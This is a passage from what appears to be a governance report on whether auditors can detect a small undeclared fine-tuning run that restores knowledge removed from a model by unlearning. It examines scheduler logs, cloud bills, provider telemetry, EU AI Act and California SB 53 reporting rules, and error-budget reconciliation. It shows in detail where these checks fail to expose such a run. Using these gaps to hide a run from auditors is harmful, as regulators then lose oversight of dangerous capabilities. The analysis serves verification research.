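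Larger runs lose more of their time, because failures come more often and restarts take longer. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 accelerators, the size of the example cluster, would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart. With 10-minute restarts, only 44% of the time would be useful. Their new method restarts only the part of the run that contains the failure, which raises the useful share to 80%. The 44% may be too pessimistic. On 32,000 accelerators, they measured 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight accelerators to a server, a run on the example cluster would fail about every 50 minutes and lose about 20% of its time even with full restarts.

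Repeated steps can also use a lot of compute. Kokolis and colleagues found that large jobs typically save a checkpoint every hour, so a failure loses half an hour of work on average. For a job on 1,024 accelerators, that is 512 accelerator-hours, enough for about 170 example runs. Jobs of this size failed about every 8 hours. Developers also repeat steps on purpose. Wan and colleagues describe engineers who change the training code, roll the run back several steps and check that the results match exactly.

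The table converts these rates into accelerator-hours on the example cluster, assuming the whole cluster behaves like the one in the source. The categories overlap, so they don't add up to a total.

| Source of slack | Reported by | Share of time | Accelerator-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed jobs | Konishi and colleagues | 0.3% | 7,200 |
| Daily variation in speed | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 1–2% | 24,000–48,000 |
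| Jobs that never used their accelerators | Sheinberg and colleagues | 2.8% | 68,000 |
| Lost training time, 9,600 accelerators | Wan and colleagues | 3% at best | 72,000 |
| Lost training time, about 32,000 accelerators | Salpekar and colleagues | 3–5% | 72,000–120,000 |
| Lost training time, up to 16,384 accelerators | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | under 10% | under 240,000 |
| Unused capacity, Meta research clusters | Kokolis and colleagues | 15–17% | 360,000–408,000 |
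| Lost training time, 100,000 accelerators, partial restarts | Salpekar and colleagues | 20% | 480,000 |
| Idle accelerators, Acme | *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* | about 30% | 720,000 |
| Lost training time, 100,000 accelerators, full restarts | Salpekar and colleagues | 56% | 1.3 million |

Even the smallest of these amounts equals 2,400 example runs. Most of the lost hours still appear in the scheduler log, because the accelerators stay assigned to a job while it restarts or repeats steps. But an auditor would have difficulty checking whether the training a developer declared needed all the hours its jobs used, because the answer depends on how long every stall lasted. If restarting the whole example cluster takes one second longer than the auditor assumes, the estimate is off by 28 accelerator-hours, or about nine example runs.

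### Small jobs in published traces

An auditor could avoid these averages by going through the log job by job. Several operators have published statistics from their logs, known as traces, which suggest roughly how many entries that would involve. In every trace below, small jobs make up most of the entries and use little of the total time.

| Trace | Accelerators | Jobs | Jobs counted as small | Share of jobs | Share of accelerator time |
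|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's Kalos cluster, 2023 | 2,416 | 20,000 | Evaluation jobs, typically under 4 accelerators | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Meta research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues | 24,000 | 4 million | Jobs that fit on one server of 8 accelerators | over 90% | under 10% |
| SAKURAONE, 2024–2025, Konishi and colleagues | 800 | – | Jobs on one server of 8 accelerators | 76.9% | 1.8% |

Acme's other cluster, Seren, ran 664,000 jobs on 2,288 accelerators in the same six months, so the number of jobs depends heavily on what a cluster is used for. SAKURAONE is the most recent and most specialised of the three. A single project used it to adapt language models to Japanese medical text, yet three-quarters of its jobs each used only one server.

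Users of the Meta clusters submitted about 11,600 jobs a day. With the same number of jobs per accelerator, the example cluster would have 48,000 a day. At the combined rate of the two Acme clusters, it would have about 79,000. Reading one day's log at a minute per entry would take at least 800 hours. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 training jobs in three months at ByteDance, a big developer, or about 8,500 a day.

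The example run's size wouldn't make it stand out. Kokolis and colleagues' figures imply that jobs on one server or less used an average of at most about 4 A100-hours. The example run would take about 9 A100-hours, roughly twice as much as an average small job, and the log contains tens of thousands of small jobs a day.

Filtering out very short jobs would shorten the list, since half of Acme's jobs ended within 2 minutes, too soon for the example run on eight accelerators. The counters could shorten it further, because many small jobs barely use their accelerators. At SAKURAONE, jobs on one server spent 69% of their time below 20% GPU utilization, probably because they included a lot of data preparation and evaluation. A fine-tuning run would usually keep its accelerators busier than that. But the filtered list would still contain all the ordinary fine-tuning runs of about the same size,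 and a large developer has many.

A job's final status is also a weak clue. At SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of accelerator time, because people set generous limits on training length and stopped once the model was no longer improving. On the larger Meta cluster, only 60% of jobs ran to completion.

### What a scheduler log can and cannot resolve

If someone submits a fine-tuning run as its own job, the log will contain an entry for it, however small the run. Konishi and colleagues timed a benchmark close to the example run. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA in 28 minutes on one server, or 3.8 accelerator-hours. An entry for such a job would record who submitted it, when it started and ended, and how many accelerators it had.

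This is useful for checking a declared unlearning run, because the auditor knows roughly what to look for and can check whether a job of the right size ran at the stated time. A match is consistent with the developer's account, though many other jobs would have left a similar entry. To rule out a relearning run, the auditor would have to clear every entry of a plausible size. The log isn't enough for that, because it doesn't record which weights a job loaded, what text it trained on or what it saved. A job that restored the removed knowledge and one that taught the model to write better emails could have identical entries apart from their names.

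Log entries also don't match training runs one to one. Wan and colleagues show one model's 10-day training on 1,000 accelerators, which faults and code changes split into 28 runs. On one of the Meta clusters, the scheduler requeued a single 1,024-accelerator job 35 times. Conversely, one job may cover several versions of a program, because ByteDance's system can update a job's training code while keeping the same machines. At SAKURAONE, about one in seven jobs on 17 to 32 servers ran for more than a week. A week on 32 servers comes to 43,000 accelerator-hours in one entry, 14,000 times as much as the example run, and the log has no breakdown of what the job did in that time.

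A scheduler's log covers only the accelerators it manages and the work that goes through it. Acme's trace omits the separate clusters it used for running finished models and for subjects such as autonomous driving. A log can also omit accelerators under repair. On Meta's research clusters, a server that fails a health check is unavailable for jobs until someone fixes it, but engineers may still run programs on it, and some of those programs are training runs. Salpekar and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool that trains a model on suspect servers and compares the results to find chips that occasionally make arithmetic errors. To account for all the work on a cluster, an auditor would also need records of this testing, a complete list of the accelerators, and the times when each was out of service.

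## What cloud bills and provider records show

To bill a developer for rented accelerators, a cloud provider records which machines the developer had and for how long. How much these records show about a short run depends on what the developer bought.

### How providers sell compute

The simplest way to buy cloud compute is to rent a machine on demand and pay only while it is on. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that providers bill these machines in increments ranging from a second to an hour. If a customer starts a machine with eight accelerators, does the example run and switches the machine off after 22 minutes, per-second billing adds a line for 0.37 machine-hours to the bill.

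Large developers can't count on finding enough free machines, so they reserve capacity in advance. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, charges the on-demand rate for reserved machines whether or not they are running, according to AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*. A customer that reserves 20 machines and runs 15 pays for 15 active machines and 5 unused ones. Starting an unused machine for the example run would move 22 minutes from the unused line of the bill to the active line and leave the total unchanged. If the machine was already on, neither line would change, because AWS counts a machine as used once the customer has started it, even if no program is running on it.

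Other reservations work similarly. AWS's *Reserved Instances billing* describes a discount scheme in which a customer pays for the full term however little it uses the machines. The bill still has usage lines for those machines, but AWS's *Line item details* gives their rate as zero. For a Capacity Block, which reserves AI machines for a set period, the customer pays the whole price in advance. Later bills list used and unused time and add charges only for some operating systems, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*.

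The biggest customers sign contracts for whole clusters. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, expected $66.8 billion of future revenue from committed contracts. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes clusters that let researchers train models, run finished ones and do reinforcement learning on the same machines. A developer with such a contract pays nothing extra for a fine-tuning run, because it has already paid for the time. A developer with its own data centre gets no cloud bill for its accelerators.

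A customer can also buy fine-tuning itself instead of machine time. Together AI, a company that fine-tunes and hosts open models, charges by the token. RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025), a guide from Stanford University, describes the process: the customer uploads a dataset, starts a job, and gets back a file of LoRA weights that it can use on its own machines. Together AI's *Pricing* gives the number of tokens on the bill as

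epochs × training tokens + evaluations × validation tokens,

where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and validation data is text that the customer sets aside for checking progress. Five epochs on 2 million tokens would make up the 10 million tokens of the example run. The price per token depends on the size of the model, the training method, and whether the job uses LoRA.

| Arrangement | What the customer pays for | What the example run adds to the bill |
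|---|---|---|
| Machine on demand | Time the machine is on | 0.37 machine-hours, or nothing if the machine was already on |
| Capacity reservation | Reserved time, used or unused | Nothing in total; at most a shift from unused to used |
| Capacity Block | The whole block, in advance | At most a shift from unused to used, and an operating-system charge |
| Long-term lease of a cluster | The contract | Nothing |
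| Fine-tuning by the token | Tokens processed | 10 million tokens |
| Own data centre | No accelerator bill | No accelerator bill |

### The detail in a billing export

Customers can download their bills as tables. AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* lets them choose hourly, daily or monthly rows and, optionally, a separate row for each machine. Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* lists usage by the hour, also with a row for each machine. Microsoft has offered less detail. In *Learning FOCUS*, Microsoft employee micflan (2025) wrote that the company's cost data was only available by day and that hourly exports were planned. Microsoft's documentation for the Chinese edition of its cloud still describes daily figures.

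Finer time steps in billing records wouldn't help much. If a customer starts a machine only for the example run, even a monthly row for that machine will show 0.37 hours. If the machine is on all month, an hourly export will contain the same 720 one-hour rows whether the machine was fine-tuning models, answering users' questions or sitting idle.

The columns in a cloud bill don't establish whether a machine was used for fine-tuning. An AWS line can include the account, the type of charge, the machine's identifier, the start and end times and the amount of use. The "operation" column might contain "RunInstances", which means only that a machine was on. Some optional columns add detail closer to that of a scheduler log. AWS can divide a machine's cost between containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Google Cloud can add the name and type of each workload on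 Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers. An auditor might then find a separate entry for a short job, but customers choose the names, as they do in a scheduler log, so the name may not identify the job as fine-tuning.

These details also depend on settings that the customer controls. Google Cloud warns that data may be missing for periods when the customer had switched the export off. AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows past spending, keeps hourly figures for only 14 days, but daily and monthly figures for up to 14 months. Providers presumably hold better records internally. Heim and colleagues note that every provider must have systems for metering use accurately, although none of the major ones publishes its exact procedures.

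### The example run on a monthly bill

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per accelerator-hour, while advertised on-demand rates had a median of $3.53. The example run of 3 accelerator-hours would cost $8.22 at the first price and $10.59 at the second. NVIDIA's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Its peak speed is a little over twice that of an H100, so the same run would take less time and cost about $12.

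CostBench's *Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing Change* (2026) lists fine-tuning prices from $0.48 to $8 per million tokens. At those prices, the example run's 10 million tokens would cost between $4.80 and $80. The cost would probably be above the minimum, since prices vary with model size and a 70-billion-parameter model is fairly large for an open model.

Renting the example cluster for a 30-day month at $2.74 would cost

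100,000 × 720 hours × $2.74 = $197 million.

The example run is one 24-millionth of that. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense averaged about $1.5 billion a month in the first half of 2026, or 180 million times the price of the run.

The hours on a bill are much better evidence of compute use than the dollars. An auditor who has only the dollar total faces a further error in estimating hours, because rental prices change. The index of completed rentals had risen 4.6% in 30 days, so dividing October's $197 million by the price of a month earlier would give 3.3 million accelerator-hours too many, enough for 1.1 million example runs. Refunds and credits can also change the total, sometimes after the provider has issued the final bill.

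### What providers can observe beyond the bill

Providers monitor their machines to keep them working. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect data on power consumption and on network traffic between machines, and that some also collect readings from each accelerator. Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. CoreWeave offers its customers health checks on individual accelerators, servers and racks.

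This information is most useful for recognising very large training runs. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to keep tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. The example run fits on one server, so it needs no training traffic between servers. Its training text is only about 50 megabytes. Loading the model's weights moves about 140 gigabytes, but so does starting a server that answers users' questions with the same model.

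Some providers also sell software that records much more. CoreWeave, for example, owns Weights & Biases, which developers use to track training experiments. These logs could help an auditor a great deal, but customers decide which runs to track.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider how a regulator could use provider data to check the size of a declared training run. Like Heim and colleagues, they conclude that a customer's total compute is only an upper bound on any single run, since the customer may have divided it between many uses. This is true whether the provider estimates the total from rented hours or from measurements.

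Running the example cluster for a month at 40% of peak speed gives a bound of about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is far too high to exclude the example run. Erben and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of measurement for a more precise figure, which could help with a run that uses much of the cluster.

Erben and colleagues add that provider data may be less valuable when the developer and the provider belong to the same company, as with Google DeepMind. A European regulator's legal reach is also limited, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for data to prove compliance. This could work well for a declared unlearning run, because the developer wants to prove it took place.

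### Training split between accounts or providers

A developer might divide a large training run between several accounts or cloud companies so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers could notice this. The paper assumes that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they share reports of large workloads with each other or with a regulator.

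The method first compares each workload with thresholds for total operations, operations per second, and the rate of traffic between machines. A workload that exceeds any of them counts as at least "potentially training". The method then adds up each customer's flagged workloads, combining those that run one after another and those that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within three or four years, the regulator inspects the customer.

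Seferis and Fist support the method by reasoning through each way of dividing a run, but they did not test it on real workloads. The reasoning is fairly convincing for very large runs, because the parts still have to add up to the same total. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest flagging individual workloads of 10²⁴ operations or more. A workload of 10²⁴ operations is about 240,000 times the size of the example run and would take the whole example cluster about seven hours.

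The example run would also fall below the other two thresholds. Training with 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, while the eight H100s in the example run perform about 3 × 10¹⁵. The run also sends no traffic between servers. The method would therefore label it "non-training" and leave it out when adding up the customer's workloads. Even adding up every workload correctly wouldn't expose the run, because a relearning run of this size is complete and not part of a larger one.

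Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because very few companies can afford to train leading models. But if the thresholds were low enough to flag the example run, inspectors could face tens of thousands of jobs a day from the example cluster alone.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that if a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the safety fine-tuning with little compute. Ideally, they would want this to take about as much compute as training the model did. They consider it mainly a concern for future open models. But a developer has the weights of its own models, so it can do similar low-compute fine-tuning without publishing anything.

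### Where bills help

An upper bound is more useful when the customer is small. Suppose a company receives a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model after unlearning, and its cloud bill for the month shows 2 accelerator-hours. It can't have done the example run with that provider, but it could have done a much shorter one, like the attack by Ataee and Triantafillou. If the company instead rents a single server with eight accelerators for the whole month, the bill covers 5,760 accelerator-hours and no longer rules out the run.

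Per-token fine-tuning bills are better evidence because they show that training happened and how much text it used. The provider also receives the training data and produces the new weights, so it could in principle keep copies of both for an auditor. Together AI lists two training methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example text, and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Supervised fine-tuning is enough for relearning, while the unlearning method RMU needs access to the model's internal activations. If a small company's only purchase is a fine-tuning job on a model that has been through unlearning, an auditor has a specific job to ask about.

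The auditor would still need to know who the customer is and whether it has accounts elsewhere. Providers already collect names, payment details and internet addresses, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information. They suggest stricter checks for customers that want enough hardware to train a leading model, like the checks banks use, which can include finding out who ultimately owns a company. Erben and colleagues also discuss identifying customers whose access to compute exceeds a threshold. Large developers would be easy to identify under such rules, but their bills are so large that a relearning run wouldn't stand out. To cover the small customers whose bills might show one, providers would have to verify the identity of people who spend ten dollars on compute.

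## Which runs developers must declare

An auditor can subtract only the work that a developer has declared, so compute accounting depends on what developers have to report. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. They require developers to report on their models, but not to list the runs that produced them.

### What the AI Act asks for

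The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a working test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can produce language or turn text into images or video. Models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, face stricter rules. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, has the same figure.

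A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts, since developers have to plan and reserve the compute by then. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the model's total compute throughout its life. But a model crosses the threshold only once, so later fine-tuning by the same developer shouldn't trigger another notification.

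Developers must also keep technical documentation, which under *Annex XI* of the Act includes the training methods, data, compute and training time. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must add, where applicable, a detailed description of adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. An unlearning run on a leading model should therefore appear in the documentation, though not necessarily as a separate entry.

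The *Model Documentation Form* shows how general these descriptions can be. It is part of a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The form recommends 400 words for the main stages of training, and its sample answer covers everything after the original training in one sentence. The European AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, sees the form only if it asks, and may request only the items it strictly needs.

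One field on the form, for evidence of authenticity, could help identify a model. This evidence could be a secure hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if any weight in the file changes. But developers need to supply the evidence only where it is available, and a web address is enough for a model offered as an online service.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

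### How accurate the figures have to be

Under the guidelines, any compute that directly updates a model's weights counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. That includes unlearning and relearning runs. The compute used to generate private artificial training data counts too, even if the developer discards some of the data.

Developers can leave out evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments in generating data, the training of auxiliary models, and recomputation to save memory. These exclusions make sense for estimating what a model can do, but they leave the declared figure much less useful for reconciliation. Final training runs use only a small part of research and development compute, so an honest developer could follow the guidelines exactly and still leave much of its research compute undeclared.

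Developers can estimate total compute from hardware use or from the size of the model and its training data, using the formulas in the earlier sections. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, because precise numbers may be hard to get, especially before training has finished. Developers must document their assumptions and report the result to two significant figures.

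The guidelines' sample reported figure is 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A 30% error in it would be 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for 1.6 million example runs. Even if the developer knew the exact total, rounding it to two significant figures could hide up to 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for about 119,000 example runs.

A single assumption can change a compute estimate considerably. In one calculation, the Commission takes a model trained for 370,000 accelerator-hours on H100s, assumes the chips reached 50% of peak speed, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming 40% would give 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The difference equals the compute of about 31,000 example runs, and both figures are acceptable under the 30% rule.

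The documentation form is even less precise about training time. Developers enter the number of accelerator-days to at least one significant figure, such as 2 × 10⁵ H100-days. Rounding that number could hide 50,000 H100-days, or 1.2 million accelerator-hours, while the example run takes about an eighth of one H100-day. Stricter measurement rules don't seem close. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models.

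### Changes to an existing model

The AI Act treats later changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. If the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the European Commission regards the result as the same model, whether or not it is already on the market. The developer must keep the documentation up to date and continue to assess systemic risks.

Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission uses a threshold of one third of the original training compute. Its *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold, and presents that as a way to let companies build on existing models without excessive burden.

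The threshold is a fraction of the original training compute because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed number of FLOP would let developers train a small model on more text than a large one before new duties applied. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, original training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500,000 times the compute of the example run.

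The one-third rule is only indicative, and the guidelines are not legally binding. A small run that restored dangerous knowledge might count as a significant change in systemic risk even though it used almost no compute. But a regulator would have to know about the run before making that argument.

### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) noted that the revoked American executive order left open whether fine-tuning counted at all.

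SB 53 uses compute to determine which models it covers, but it doesn't require developers to include a compute figure in their public reports. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, including information such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

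These larger companies also write their own policies on which modifications are substantial. Restoring knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon might well count as substantial, but the duty to publish applies only when the company releases the modified model. If the company keeps the model for internal use, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. The law doesn't require those summaries to list training runs.

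One rule in SB 53 could apply to a run of any size. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model and then secretly restored it could break this rule, though the state would still need evidence, perhaps from an employee. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify them.

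Six companies also made voluntary commitments in a September 2026 accord with the White House. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors working inside a company could learn much more about individual runs than either law requires developers to declare. The standards will probably determine whether auditors see records of those runs.

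### The argument over thresholds

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They point out that developers can estimate training compute in advance and that outsiders may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Training compute also tracks cost, so rules with high thresholds fall mainly on companies with a lot of money. California's legislature similarly wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, although it acknowledged that their models might need regulation later.

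For knowledge removal, the main objection to using a cumulative total is that a small change can have large effects while barely increasing the total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* notes that modest further development of a highly capable model can substantially alter its capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos give examples of models that developers fine-tuned with less than 10% of the original training compute, and stress that the effects can be large on narrow tasks.

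Their own proposal addresses a different problem, in which a developer extensively fine-tunes a model below a threshold to make it as capable as one above it. They found that fine-tuning improves performance by about 2%, a statistically significant gain, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute, so they suggest counting fine-tuning when it exceeds 15%. That is a reasonable cutoff for general ability, but relearning may restore knowledge of one dangerous subject without changing general performance much. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, 15% of the original compute would be enough for 225,000 of the example runs.

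SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A model already covered by the bill would have counted as a new one if its fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Only enormous fine-tuning runs would have met this threshold.

Defenders of thresholds can argue that the threshold only selects models for oversight, and that other duties cover later changes. The AI Act partly supports this argument. It requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to keep assessing its risks, so restoring dangerous knowledge should lead to a new assessment however little compute it takes. But the regulator relies on the developer to disclose the change.

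Lower thresholds would cover more runs but would also have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues (2025) make the strictest proposal, a draft international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence. It would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP and monitor training runs of 10²² FLOP or more. The example run uses about 1/2,400 of the compute at which monitoring would begin.

The table compares these thresholds with the example run. The last column shows how long the whole example cluster would need at 40% of peak speed. The two rows that depend on original training compute use the 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

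| Threshold | FLOP | Example runs | Time on the example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 24 million | 29 days |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 million | 8.7 days |
| AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 2.4 million | 2.9 days |
| EU guidelines, modification by another company | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 | 15 hours |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning that should count | 9.5 × 10²³ | 225,000 | 6.6 hours |
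| Scher and colleagues, ban on fine-tuning | 10²³ | 24,000 | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring of training | 10²² | 2,400 | 4 minutes |
| Example run | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 0.1 seconds |

A general threshold low enough to cover the example run would also cover all the ordinary jobs of that size. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that strict accounting can burden companies and create security risks when they hand over sensitive information.

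### A duty to declare every run on one model

A regulator could avoid much of that burden by dropping the size threshold only for models it has certified as having had some knowledge removed. The developer of such a model would have to declare every run that changed its weights after certification.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends an itemised report, which is the closest published idea. For each distinct activity, including fine-tuning, the developer would describe the purpose and show how it calculated the compute. Even an unlearning run that didn't count towards a threshold would appear in the report, because the developer would have to justify leaving it out of the total. But an "activity" could include many runs, so a certified model would need a stricter rule.

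The regulator would also have to define what counts as a change. The duty to declare should cover weights added with LoRA as well as the original ones. It should apply to every copy of the certified model and include merging its weights with another model's. If customers can fine-tune the model through an online service, the regulator would have to decide who declares those runs. The European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model.

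Such a duty would give the auditor a specific list to check. Each declared run should match a job in the scheduler log, with a suitable length and number of accelerators. The duty would also make an undeclared run a violation in itself, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the run had restored dangerous knowledge. If an employee reported a run that wasn't on the list, the regulator could act on that report alone.

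Regulators couldn't enforce the duty by checking a developer's total FLOP, though. Adding the example run to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of original training gives 6.300004 × 10²⁴, which changes only the seventh significant figure, and developers report two under EU rules. Reporting more digits wouldn't help, because a developer who left the run off the list would also leave it out of the total.

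## Reconciling declared runs with total compute

Even if a developer declares every run honestly, the auditor may find compute that the declarations don't explain, because every figure in the comparison has some error. Whether that unexplained compute could include a relearning run depends on the size of the combined error.

### The balance

The auditor starts with all the accelerator time in a cluster and subtracts everything the developer can explain:

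unexplained remainder = measured total − declared training − serving − experiments − idle and lost time.

Suppose the example cluster loses 15% of the day to idle accelerators and stalled jobs, about the unused share on Meta's research clusters. Suppose also that it divides the rest as OpenAI seems to, with half for serving and a tenth of the other half for final training runs. The table gives each item a standard deviation of 1%, which is the typical size of an error. About two-thirds of measurements fall within one standard deviation of the true value.

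| Item | Accelerator-hours in a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Measured total | 2,400,000 | 24,000 |
| Declared training | 102,000 | 1,020 |
| Serving | 1,020,000 | 10,200 |
| Experiments | 918,000 | 9,180 |
| Idle and lost time | 360,000 | 3,600 |
| Unexplained remainder | 0 | 27,900 |

In this example the developer has declared everything, so the true remainder is zero. The auditor's estimate would typically be off by about 27,900 accelerator-hours, and it would be negative as often as positive. On days when it was negative, the declared work would appear to have used more accelerator-hours than the cluster had.

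An error of 1% is optimistic for most of these items. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% in declared training compute, and developers can leave exploratory research out of the declared figure. For experiments, the auditor would have to rely on whatever internal records the developer keeps.

### How errors combine

The five errors in the table add up to 48,000 accelerator-hours, but the error in the remainder is smaller because independent errors partly cancel. To combine them, the auditor squares each one, adds the squares and takes the square root:

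√(24,000² + 1,020² + 10,200² + 9,180² + 3,600²) ≈ 27,900.

Squaring the errors gives the most weight to the largest one. If the figure for experiments had an error of 10% instead of 1%, the standard deviation of the remainder would rise to 95,500. Measuring everything else perfectly would then lower it only to 91,800.

Errors with a common cause don't cancel in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) encounters both kinds of error when it checks stocks of nuclear material. Its safeguards glossary defines random error as error that varies from one measurement to the next, and so averages out over many measurements. Systematic error stays constant over a series of measurements, so repeating them doesn't reduce it.

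Suppose each of the 100,000 accelerators has its own meter with an error of 1%, or 0.24 hours a day. If the errors are independent, the error in the total is 0.24 × √100,000, or about 76 accelerator-hours. If every meter reads 1% too high because of the same software fault, the error is 24,000 accelerator-hours.

Compute accounting has many possible sources of systematic error. An auditor might use the wrong peak speed for a type of chip, or apply one utilization figure to thousands of jobs, and taking more readings would only repeat the mistake. A shared error cancels if it affects both sides of the balance equally, for example if one clock times both the cluster and its jobs. Auditors therefore have a reason to take all the figures from a single scheduler log, but the hours in that log add up no matter what the jobs did, so the comparison would no longer test whether the declared work needed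 those hours.

Extending the balance over a longer period makes large runs easier to detect but small ones harder. Over 30 days, a daily error of 27,900 accelerator-hours grows to 153,000 if the errors are independent and to 837,000 if they are the same every day. An undeclared run that continues all month also grows 30-fold, so it stands out at least as clearly as it did on the first day. The example run uses only 3 accelerator-hours in total, however long the period is.

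### The smallest run a balance can reveal

The auditor has to choose how large a remainder should raise an alarm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations will give a false alarm 5% of the time when the true remainder is zero.

An undeclared run adds its own size to the remainder. If the run is exactly as large as the alarm level, random error will push the remainder below that level half the time, and the auditor will miss it. To reduce missed runs to 5%, the run has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. So

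detection limit = 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard deviations of the remainder.

For the balance above, that is 92,000 accelerator-hours, or about 31,000 example runs. The next table shows how the auditor's chance of getting an alarm on a given day varies with the amount of undeclared work that day.

| Undeclared work | Accelerator-hours | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| Example run | 3 | 5.001% |
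| Example run with 100 times the compute | 290 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 accelerators all day | 24,000 | 22% |
| 3,800 accelerators all day | 92,000 | 95% |
| A tenth of the cluster all day | 240,000 | over 99.99% |

The example run has practically no effect on the chance of an alarm, so the auditor can't infer from an alarm or its absence whether the run took place. To find it at the stated rates, the auditor would need a standard deviation of 3 ÷ 3.29 = 0.91 accelerator-hours, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷ of the day's total. The auditor would have to know the combined working time of 100,000 accelerators to within 55 minutes of one accelerator's time.

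Accepting 20% false alarms and 20% missed runs lowers the detection limit only by about half, to 47,000 accelerator-hours. Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for a daily check, since it means about 18 false alarms a year at an honest company. Lowering the rate to 1% would mean fewer than four a year, but would raise the detection limit to 111,000 accelerator-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with an ambiguous finding should first ask for clarification, and proceed to focused investigations or a temporary pause of the cluster only if necessary.

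### When two estimates of one run disagree

Declared training is a small part of total compute, but the auditor can check it in more than one way. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a hardware-based estimate of each declared run's compute with a parameter-based one, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

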